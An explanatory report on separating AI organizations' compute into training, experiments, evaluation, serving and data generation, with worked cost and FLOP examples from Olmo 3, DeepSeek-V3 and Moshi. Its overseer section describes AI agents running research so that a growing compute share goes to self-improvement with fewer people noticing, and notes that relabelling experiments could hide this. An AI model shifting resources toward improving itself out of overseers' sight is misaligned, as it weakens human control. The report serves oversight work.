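# Separating training, inference and experimentation compute in AI organizations' accounts

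## What compute is, how it is measured and why its uses are separated

Compute is the processing work that computer chips do to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic owns or rents a large pool of specialised chips, often graphics processing units (GPUs), and uses them to train new models, run research experiments, test models and answer customers. The same chip can work on the company's next model in the morning and a customer's question in the afternoon, and the rental bill is the same either way. Accounts that separate these uses show readers how much of the pool goes into improving the organization's own AI.

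Most discussions of AI compute divide it into training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, argue that this popular picture leaves out most of what happens in research and development (R&D). Companies also spend compute on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models they never release.

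### The life of one model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is computation that updates the weights. Inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce output.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published nearly everything about how it made them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step before it answers. Training began with pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce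 it. Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on material rich in mathematics and code and one that taught the model to handle long documents.

Post-training took about nine more days. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores each attempt (called a rollout), and the training program updates the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Along the way the team tested the model on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. This testing is also inference, because it doesn't change the weights. The work took about 56 days from start to final test on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The institute then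 released the weights and opened a public demonstration. Every reply to a user from then on is also inference, of the kind called serving.

The 56 days cover little beyond the runs that led to the model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the whole Olmo 3 project, across both model sizes, at 8.34 million GPU-hours. Development, meaning trial runs, failed runs and comparisons between recipes, took 82.2% of that.

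### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit of arithmetic work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. For a model with N active parameters, two approximations do most of the work in this field:

- training costs about 6N FLOP per token trained on;
- inference costs about 2N FLOP per token generated.

"Active" matters because some designs send each token through only part of the network, and the parameters that sit out add no arithmetic.

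Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which requires two calculations for each layer of the network. One finds how the error would change if the layer's weights changed, which is used to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N operations and the total is 6N, three times as much per token as inference.

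The factor of three is a typical value. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, writing for the research group Epoch AI, worked through the equations and then counted operations in small test networks with a profiling tool. They found that the backward pass took between one and three times as many operations as the forward pass. The ratio is lowest for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass anything back to, and highest when the program updates the weights after very few examples, because the update itself then takes up a noticeable share of the operations. The ratio is close to two for deep networks that process many examples per update, which is how companies train large models. The rule is still in ordinary use. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), for example, counts the compute for its training runs with the same 2N plus 4N.

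The approximation is less accurate for long texts. To produce each token, the model also uses the preceding text, and 2N omits the computation this takes. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted part, as a fraction of 2N, equals the length of the context divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers it uses to represent each token). They worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens, where the omission hardly matters. Olmo 3's rollouts were up to 32,768 tokens long. For a model with a width of 5,000, the last token of a rollout of that length takes about 55% more compute than 2N.

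For Olmo 3's pretraining, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. Serving the model takes 64 billion FLOP per token, so it would have to generate about 16.5 trillion tokens, three times the number used in pretraining, before serving used as much compute as pretraining.

### Four units for one piece of work

Nobody rents chips by the FLOP. To get from arithmetic to hardware one needs the chip's peak rate and its utilization, the share of that peak that a job actually achieves:

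chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3600)

Consider an example run of 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips, which have a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilization, each chip performs about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run needs about 8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $16 million. Olmo 3's largest pretraining run used roughly 1.36 kilowatt-hours of data-center electricity per chip-hour, based on the totals that Morrison and colleagues report. At that rate, the example run needs about 11 gigawatt-hours.

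| Unit | The example run | What it captures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10^25 | The arithmetic, whichever chip did it | Memory traffic, waiting, numerical precision |
| Chip-hours | 8 million | How long the job kept scarce hardware from other jobs | How fast the chip is and how hard it worked |
| Energy | About 11 GWh | Physical consumption, sometimes visible from outside | How efficient the chip is and what it was doing |
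| Money | $16 million | The sacrifice, on the same scale as wages and revenue | Changes and differences in price |

The conversion depends on utilization, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why it stays well below 100%: chips wait for data from memory and for one another, and few jobs divide evenly among thousands of chips. The guide suggests 30% for large language models and cites teams that reached between 43% and 62% with considerable effort. Olmo 3's pretraining used 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP and took about 977,000 chip-hours by the published timetable. Those figures imply a utilization of about 30%, including restarts after crashes. Denain and Wu allow a range of 15% to 35% for pretraining utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 for the price of a chip-hour. Across those ranges, the example run costs from $12 million to $56 million.

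FLOP is a good measure of how much computation went into a model. It is less suited to inference, because a model that generates one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and faster links between chips, which a count of operations doesn't capture. Such a count also treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a more precise 16-bit one, though the same chip performs 8-bit operations considerably faster.

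Chip-hours are easy to record, and they include time a chip spends waiting. Including that time can be useful because nobody else can use the chip while it waits, but equal chip-hours can represent very different amounts of work. In the reinforcement learning of one Olmo 3 model, the chips that generated rollouts and the chips that updated weights ran for the same number of GPU-hours, but Morrison and colleagues found that the chips generating rollouts used 4.7 times as much energy. Hours on different types of chip also can't be meaningfully added together. The same project used 4.9 million hours on an older type of AMD chip to generate data, and its accounts list those hours separately from the H100 hours.

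Energy is a useful measure of compute because outsiders can sometimes observe it. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI used the figure to estimate how many chips OpenAI has. Such estimates depend on where the power is measured. Using Morrison and colleagues' multipliers for other server equipment and for cooling, a data center draws about 2.1 times the power of its GPUs alone.

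Measuring compute in money lets accountants compare it with salaries and sales, but the price of the same work changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median on-demand price of the newest generation of chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. The price for the generation that includes the H100 was $1.60. Two dollars an hour is therefore a reasonable round figure for the example, but it is too low for a company with new hardware.

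The choice of unit can change the shares as well as the totals. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that roughly 10% went to the final training runs of released models. They warn that this is a share of spending, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If the final runs achieved 35% utilization and everything else 15%, at the same hourly price, the final runs would account for about 21% of the FLOP. Comparing one company's spending share with another's FLOP share can therefore show a difference that does not exist.

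### Sorting by operation and sorting by purpose

After choosing a unit, an organization still has to decide whether to group jobs by operation or by purpose. Classification by operation separates jobs that update weights from those that generate output. Under classification by purpose, the division is between jobs that improve the organization's own models and jobs that serve others. An engineer can often identify the operation from the software that is running, but identifying the purpose requires knowing who ordered the job and where its output went.

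Classifying compute by operation and classifying it by purpose give the same result for much of the work. Pretraining updates weights and improves the organization's model, while replying to a customer generates output and serves someone else. The two classifications differ for the rollouts of reinforcement learning, which generate output in order to improve the model. Morrison and colleagues describe the system that produces these rollouts as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment", and for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model it consumed 87% of the energy of the last two post-training stages. Someone who equates "inference" with "serving customers" would wrongly attribute that energy to customer use.

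*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) applies the same distinction to policy. AI companies have been getting better results by having models do more computation each time they are used. Ord argues that the consequences depend on whether the extra inference serves outside users or is used inside the company to train models. Inference in deployment would change the business model of frontier AI and undermine rules that depend on training compute. Inference during training could lead to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build its successor. A single total for inference compute does not show how much went to each use.

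### Who needs the division

An investor who wants to know whether a company earns money on what it sells has reason to care how it divides compute costs between inference and research. Serving costs rise with sales, whereas the cost of developing the next model is an investment in later sales. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports from December 2025, put Anthropic's revenue for that year at $4.5 billion, its inference cost at $2.7 billion and its spending on training at $4.1 billion. Those figures give a gross margin of 40%. If Anthropic reclassified $1 billion of the inference cost as research, the margin would rise to 62%, even though it had used its chips in the same way.

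Regulators ask a narrower question about how large a particular model is. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the thresholds in existing AI rules apply to the cumulative compute used to train a model. Applying them requires a FLOP figure for each model that excludes the compute later used to run it, since a small model with many users can consume more in total than a large model with few. However, *Beyond Training* points to repeated sampling and longer reasoning as ways to get more ability from a model after training, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable for governance.

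The third reader is an overseer, inside or outside the organization, who wants to know whether it puts its resources into improving itself. This matters most when AI systems largely run the organization. If AI agents propose the experiments, write the code and schedule the jobs, fewer people are in a position to notice that a growing share of compute goes to improving the agents. The self-improvement share measures this as the compute used to improve the organization's own AI systems, divided by all its compute. Calculating it requires classifying compute by purpose, because classifying by operation would count both rollouts and the work of internal research agents as inference.

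*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies break their compute use down further, into categories including pretraining, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. It suggests comparing internal inference with external deployment in particular. Both grow as a company grows, so if internal inference grows faster than external deployment, that could be a sign that AI is taking over research work.

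Economists want part of the same breakdown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. In one version of their model, the response of research effort to a gain in AI capability equals the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the same model, multiplied by the share of R&D spending that goes to inference for research. They have rough estimates of the relative value, but their table of evidence lists "No data available" for the spending share, and they ask companies to publish it.

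A high self-improvement share is not by itself evidence that an organization has drifted from human direction. People ran OpenAI in 2024, and its share was roughly three quarters, based on an estimated $5 billion of R&D compute and the $1.8 billion for inference given in press reports collected by Epoch AI. The figures for Anthropic in 2025 give about 60%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario about a company that has largely automated its research, leaves about a fifth of compute for outside users, which implies a share near 80%. The first two shares are rough estimates and the third is a forecast, but OpenAI's share is close enough to the automated company's that an overseer could hardly distinguish the two companies by the level of the share.

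The share of compute used for AI R&D can also rise for ordinary reasons. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient software can reduce the compute one category needs for the same activity, and that market conditions and investors' demands affect the balance between internal and external use. Their definition of AI R&D also includes safety and security research, so a company that doubled its safety work would raise its share. To learn about human direction, an overseer has to look at the decisions behind the numbers. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this separately, with a survey of how far AI systems influence high-stakes decisions, including how to divide compute between teams.

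## Defining the categories: final training runs, experiments, evaluation and serving

*Sustainable AI*, a 2022 paper by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues at Meta, put the split of the company's AI power capacity at roughly 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Most of the models it analysed ranked and recommended content, and even for these the categories overlapped. A design moved from experimentation to training once it looked promising, but engineers often kept tuning its settings, which is a kind of experiment. Meta retrained its search models every hour, so no single run produced the final version. The company-wide split also had no share for data processing, which used 31% of the energy for one of the recommendation models.

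A language-model company needs more categories than these, and each one needs a rule clear enough that two people would put the same job in the same category.

### Eight categories

The list below sorts jobs by purpose. Its two training categories include only final training runs, so a trial run is listed under research experiments even if it uses the same software and chips as a final run.

| Category | Inclusion rule | Hard case |
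|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Jobs that train a released model on broad, general data | A short stage between pretraining and post-training stays in the final run, on its own line |
| Post-training | Jobs that adapt a released model with examples, preferences or reinforcement learning, including rollouts | A stage that several releases share counts once |
| Research experiments | Jobs that teach developers what works, without producing weights they release | A finished full-size model that nobody releases goes here |
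| Data generation | Jobs that write, label or filter training material | Running a model on practice problems to discard the easy ones goes here, although it looks like a test |
| Evaluation | Jobs that measure a model's abilities, quality or safety | Tests inside a training run go here if the organization can meter them, and otherwise stay with the run |
| Serving | Jobs that answer users outside the organization | A second answer that exists only to compare two models is evaluation |
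| Internal use | Jobs that run a model for the organization's staff or AI agents | Staff trying out an unreleased model are evaluating it only if someone records the results for a decision |
| Idle capacity | Chip-hours that no job uses | A chip that a job holds while it waits belongs to that job |

Developers disagree about where pretraining ends. *SmolLM3*, Hugging Face's post about its small model, uses "mid-training" for the stages that taught the model to handle long texts and to reason. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026), which analyses the logs of Moshi, a speech model from the laboratory Kyutai, uses "post-training" for the stage in which Moshi learned when to speak and when to listen. Stage names are therefore a poor basis for comparing two organizations unless both also describe the data and give the hours.

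Data generation should be listed separately because it can be large. Morrison and colleagues' figures imply that generating and filtering training material for Olmo 3 used about 2.03 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than the 1.95 gigawatt-hours used by all the final runs combined. Filtering meant running a model on problems and discarding those it solved too often to learn from.

In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the weights spent about 75% of the time waiting for rollouts. Under the rule for idle capacity, those hours count as post-training because no other job could use the chips. Classifying them as idle capacity would understate the compute used for post-training.

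### What belongs to a final training run

Denain and Wu define the compute of a final training run as the compute used to pretrain and post-train that specific model. One can apply this definition by tracing the released weights back through each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the random numbers at which training began. Every update along that path belongs to the final run.

Small trial runs count as experiments rather than final training, because the released model uses what developers learn from them but none of their weights. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recommends testing each proposed change in a quick experiment, keeping it if it helps, and testing the next change against the improved version. Developers call many of these experiments ablations, since they alter or remove one component to measure the effect.

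If a chip fails and the team resumes from the last checkpoint, the repeated steps are a normal part of a large job and can be counted in the final run. If the team starts again from scratch, the earlier attempt counts as a research experiment. Hugging Face restarted training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, after 1 trillion tokens, then trained it on 11 trillion. By the 6N rule, the abandoned attempt used about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 9% of the compute for the full run.

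A rollback falls between these two cases. The team returns to an earlier checkpoint because training has become unstable, changes something and continues. The released weights don't include the updates from the discarded steps, so a strict account would count those steps as experiments. Leaving them in the final run is also defensible if the organization publishes how many hours they took.

Failed runs are usually numerous and short. Of the 3,534 runs in Moshi's logs, 1,472 failed, which is 42% of the runs but only 10% of the compute. Only four failed runs used more than one GPU-year. López-Rauhut and colleagues counted a run as failed only if its results were too poor to help choose settings. Failed runs belong under research experiments, but a separate line for them is useful because a rise could come from a software bug instead of more research.

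Unreleased models also count as research experiments, however large they are, so the accounts need a definition of "released". Denain and Wu leave out models that a company served directly to customers without a public release. An organization has records of such customers, so in its own accounts it can count a model as released once anyone outside the organization can use it. A large model that only staff use would stay under experiments, preferably on its own line, because its training may cost as much as a public model's.

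Several released models may also share a base model. The larger Olmo 3 base took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, and the Allen Institute built two models on it. Post-training took another 96,561 GPU-hours for the reasoning model and 7,128 for the one that follows instructions without long reasoning. Counting the base in both models' totals would give 2.35 million GPU-hours, when only 1.22 million were used. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting a shared base once. The Olmo 3 base even included one round of fine-tuning on worked examples, because that round improved both models.

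### Reclassifying a run after it ends

Engineers can label a job at launch according to what they expect it to become, but the correct label may depend on what happens months later. A model that the company planned to release may perform too poorly to release, and a trial run may go so well that developers continue it and release the resulting model.

López-Rauhut and colleagues sorted Moshi's runs afterwards, from the logs. Their experimentation category covers early versions that differ significantly from the final design, so runs could be assigned to it only once that design existed. Runs can't be classified by timing alone either. Ablations and safety analyses took 11% of Moshi's compute, and most of that was used after the final model had finished training.

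A practical solution is to give each training run two labels. The first records the run's intended purpose at launch and never changes. The second records the outcome, and the run counts as a candidate for release until the outcome is known. Suppose a company uses 10 million chip-hours in March, of which 3 million go to a candidate run, 4 million to experiments and 3 million to serving. In May it abandons the candidate. The company should then correct the March accounts, because it used the chips in March, and publish the number of chip-hours it reclassified. Experiments rise from 40% to 70% of March compute, while serving stays at 30%. The self-improvement share remains 70%, since final runs and experiments both improve the company's own models.

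Reclassifying compute requires records that identify runs as well as jobs. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates* (2026), a small study of training methods, a reboot split eight training recipes across several processes, so 44 job records represented 36 runs. The study also warns against adding two subtotals, of about 278 and 78 GPU-hours, to the 577 GPU-hour total that already includes them. Doing so would overstate the total by more than 60%.

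Failed and preliminary work is the most likely to lack such records. The same study lacks complete timings for some of its failed attempts, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found recorded runtimes for only 271 of the 682 training runs it collected from various projects. A research-paper checklist reproduced in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) includes a question about whether the project needed more compute than its reported experiments, for example for failed attempts. The paper's answer includes an estimate of about 150 GPU-hours that was carried over from an earlier version and isn't based on timings of individual runs.

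### Tests that steer training and tests that decide on release

An account should separate two kinds of evaluation. Developers use steering tests while building a model to check progress during a run, compare checkpoints or find out which of two training recipes works better. Release tests inform decisions about a finished candidate, such as whether it is safe enough to publish. Compute used to give outside assessors access belongs with the release tests.

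The same benchmark can help steer training or inform a release decision, so its name doesn't determine its category. A test counts as steering if a bad result would have led the organization to change the training or pick another checkpoint, and as a release test if it would have led the organization to delay or restrict the release. If a bad result on a release test leads to more training, the test keeps its label and the extra training goes under post-training.

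The line between experiments and evaluation affects the self-improvement share. Tests that guide development are part of improving the model, whereas release tests measure a finished model. A company that labelled its tuning experiments as safety tests would therefore report a lower share without changing how it used its chips. Outside assessors' questions may also look like serving, because they may arrive through the same interface as customers' questions. Giving assessors separate accounts solves this problem.

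Testing inside training runs took 10% of Moshi's logged compute, excluding the language model on which Moshi was built. Checking progress on held-out data took 2.8%, and fuller evaluation took 7.2%. About a quarter of the fuller evaluation produced samples for people to judge. All of this would count as inference if compute were classified by operation, but nearly all of it was used to guide development. The published breakdown is less helpful on release tests, because it combines safety analyses with ablations in a single 11% share.

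Testing agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with software tools, costs far more than testing models on sets of short questions. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites figures from a public leaderboard showing that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model. A pass over a related benchmark that includes images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Developers may need dozens of passes while they build a system. Thirty passes over that one benchmark at $2,200 each would cost $66,000, about 2.4% of the $2.75 million price of Olmo 3's 56-day training schedule.

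Evaluation can also use compute outside the model under test. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, uses a simulated caller to talk to each agent and a language model to grade the conversations. Each agent has 1,875 conversations of four to five minutes, or roughly 125 to 156 hours in total. The caller and the grader run only for the test, so their compute is evaluation compute too.

Elapsed time can also be a misleading measure of evaluation compute. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that interaction with the test environment took 34% of the time on one web-browsing benchmark and 41% on a customer-service one. If chips are reserved for the test, they may sit idle during that time, and the idle hours count as evaluation. If the model runs on a shared service, other jobs can use the chips then.

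Evaluation has its own development costs. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software testing, cost $2,288 in fees for its main comparison of eight models and about $1,750 for later runs. Those figures exclude pilot runs and a discarded version of the prompt.

These prices are all fees for using models over the internet. They include the seller's margin, so a company that tests its own model would normally spend less. They also change over time, which is why *AstaBench* (2025) prices every evaluation from one frozen price list. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) says that the cost of a run depends on the benchmark, the model and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Costs are hard to compare unless all three are reported.

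Some research consists entirely of running models. *Evo-Harness* (2026) describes experiments on agents that build up reusable skills, which cost about $100,000 in fees in total. These runs count as research experiments because their purpose was to find out which method works, even though they look like evaluations and use the same benchmarks.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known published training cost comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The chips were 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and links. The company published these costs:

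| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Price at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported are consistent with the size of the model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million for such a run. The dollar figure assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so it is not a record of what the company paid.

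DeepSeek also stated that the costs cover only the official training and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Two central parts of the design came from DeepSeek-V2, where the company had already tested them, so some of the research belonged to an earlier project. Under the eight categories, the table gives the cost of one final training run, with no line for evaluation or for running the reasoning model whose abilities DeepSeek transferred to V3.

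Many readers took the figure to be the cost of developing the model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares the $5.6 million with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and calls DeepSeek-V3 significantly more cost-efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Neither passage mentions the costs DeepSeek excluded or explains what the OpenAI figures cover. If those figures include experiments, part of the gap comes from differences in what was counted.

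*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison because it uses training hours on broadly similar chips: 2.788 million H800 hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. These figures support a claim that DeepSeek's training run was unusually efficient, but they don't show how much either company spent on developing its training method.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes an example in which a language model and a human annotator both made mistakes when checking basic facts about DeepSeek-V3. The model wrongly concluded that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate missing from the company's paper, but it noticed that the sentence being checked gave the hours as 2,788 million, a thousand times too many. The annotator had marked the sentence as right.

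Newer disclosures by developers of open models vary just as much in what they count. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus-70B. The listed cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1 covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, but not the training of the model it started from. The entry for a Southeast Asian version of Llama gives 12,800 H200 hours and 63,360 H100 hours, all used to build on a base model that Meta had trained. Its developers should count only their own hours, but they need to name the base model, or their model will appear to have needed very little compute.

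### How large development is beside final training

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the development compute that DeepSeek had left out, for the generation of Allen Institute models before Olmo 3. The models had between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters. For each run, the researchers logged the power use of one server's GPUs several times a second and multiplied it by the number of servers. Development took 813 runs, 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. That was about half the 913 megawatt-hours used by the final runs, and about a third of the total.

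The result depends on which runs count as final. The list of final runs includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Together they used about 84 megawatt-hours. If unreleased models are counted as experiments instead, development rises to 543 megawatt-hours and the final runs fall to 829. Development then equals 66% of final training and 40% of the total.

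Later papers describe this result differently. López-Rauhut and colleagues read it as two-thirds for final training, which agrees with the energy figures. In their 2026 paper on Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues restated it as about 50% of total compute going to development. The earlier paper's tables don't support that figure. They put development at 33% by energy, and at about 41% by GPU-hours if one uses that paper's total of 1.65 million. The rise to Olmo 3's 82.2% of GPU-hours was therefore steeper than the 2026 paper suggests.

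Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, because each stage has its own settings and data to test. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's pretraining but more than 91% in every post-training stage. The final post-training runs are short, and the team tried many candidates for each.

Moshi's final runs took an even smaller share, under 4%. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite the model's novelty and Kyutai's position as a new laboratory with no earlier projects to build on. In the same project, the conventional language model at Moshi's core had a final-run share of 15.5%. A low final-run share can therefore reflect unfamiliar work as well as waste. Denain and Wu's company-wide estimates, between about 10% and 23%, cover many projects.

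DeepSeek's $5.576 million is a poor guide to the cost of the whole project because these measured shares vary so widely. If its final run had taken the same share of GPU-hours as in the 2025 study, the project would have cost about $9.5 million at the same hourly price. It would have cost $31 million with Olmo 3's share and more than $139 million with Moshi's.

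## Counting synthetic data generation and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Generating the data can take more compute than the training run that uses it, so an account needs a rule for counting it. DeepSeek's cost table for V3, for example, had no line for running the reasoning model whose abilities the company transferred to V3.

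### How a model makes training data

The simplest method is to rewrite existing text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) describes FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens built this way. A program adds an instruction to a web page, such as to turn the page into a tutorial or a mathematics problem with a worked solution, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters writes the new version. Developers mix the results with ordinary web text because models trained on the mixture did better in tests than those trained on synthetic text alone.

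SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens, took more steps to make. According to *It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and several universities, the team started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sample questions and answers, which the team used to fine-tune smaller models. One of these models wrote questions about each passage, varying the difficulty, language and intended reader. Another was given the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote out the reasoning and an answer. The team used each passage about a hundred times.

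Many methods also filter the data they generate. For programming tasks, *SERA* (2026) describes a standard approach in which a program inserts a bug into working software, a teacher model tries to repair it, and the software's tests check the repair. Developers can then discard the failed attempts, although generating them also used compute.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A student model that learns from the teacher's text is trained in the usual way. At each position, the training program compares the student's prediction with the one token the teacher generated.

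A student can also learn from the teacher's full output probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it gives a probability to every token it knows. A teacher might give 60% to "big", 30% to "large" and the rest to other words. The written text shows the student only the word the teacher picked, whereas the probabilities also show that "large" would have been a good choice. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the two errors that training tries to reduce are:

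- for written text, −log q(chosen token);
- for full probabilities, −Σ p(a) log q(a), summed over every token a.

When distillation uses the teacher's full probabilities, the teacher can process existing text and output its probabilities at each position instead of generating new text. Either way it performs about 2N FLOP per token, but processing existing text usually takes fewer chip-hours, because the model can process many positions at once, whereas it must generate new text one token at a time.

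In distillation, a team can save the teacher's token probabilities for later, as Lambert and Luccioni (2026) did in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, keeping those of the 100 most likely tokens at each position. The team can also run the teacher alongside the student during training, in which case a meter that labels whole jobs will record the teacher's inference as training.

In on-policy distillation, another variant, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the usual 6N per token for training the student, and 2N per token each for the teacher's scoring and the student's writing.

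### A worked example

Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens, and a student with 20 billion active parameters trains on all of them once.

- Teacher inference: 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Student training: 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The teacher accounts for 77% of the total. If a filter keeps one sample in four and the student still needs 5 trillion tokens, the teacher has to generate 20 trillion, which raises its inference compute to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 93% of the new total.

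If r is the teacher's size divided by the student's, and k is the fraction of generated tokens that the filter keeps, the teacher's share of compute is r / (r + 3k). When the filter keeps everything, generation uses more compute than training if the teacher is more than three times the student's size. With FinePhrase's 1.7-billion-parameter generator in place of the large teacher, the share would be only 3%. Repeating the data also lowers the share, because each extra pass adds training compute but no generation compute. Two passes would reduce the 77% to 63%.

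Now suppose the company also uses 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to serve customers. The two classifications give these results:

| | Everything kept | One sample in four kept |
|---|---|---|
| By operation: training | 12% | 5% |
| By operation: inference | 88% | 95% |
| By purpose: improving the company's own models | 50% | 77% |
| By purpose: serving customers | 50% | 23% |

With a stricter filter, the company uses more of its compute to improve its models, but the share labelled "training" falls by more than half.

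The teacher's share is even larger in chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining because it relies heavily on inference. If the teacher runs at 10% of peak and the student trains at 35%, the teacher's 77% of FLOP becomes 92% of chip-hours. Utilization can be even lower in practice. FinePhrase's generator wrote about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100, or roughly 3% of the chip's peak rate, not counting the computation needed to read the source pages.

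### Reported chip-hours for generation

Niklaus and colleagues compare the generation costs of four open datasets, all in H100-hours:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | about 352,000 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | about 14,700 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | more than 10,000 |
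| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 |

REWIRE's 352,000 hours are more than a third of the hours used by Olmo 3's largest pretraining run. The total is high mostly because the generator is large, and it isn't evidence of better data. In tests with student models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, Niklaus and colleagues found little consistent benefit from generators larger than about 1 billion parameters.

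The figure for SYNTH shows how much depends on what a team counts. *It's All Training*, which came out later, puts the final corpus at 6,145 GPU-hours instead of 4,000. It also gives a fuller record that includes development:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Generation | 10,804 |
| Training | 4,936 |
| Fine-tuning | 195 |
| Evaluation | 71 |
| Embeddings (turning passages into numbers so that a program can find related ones) | 39 |
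| Total | 16,044 |

Classified by operation, 68% of these hours are inference, but the purpose of all of them was to build datasets and models. Roughly 4,700 of the generation hours produced text outside the final corpus, so either 6,145 or 10,804 hours is a fair figure for generating SYNTH, depending on whether that text is counted. These totals leave out the calls to Gemini, which ran on Google's chips.

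### Deciding what to charge to the student

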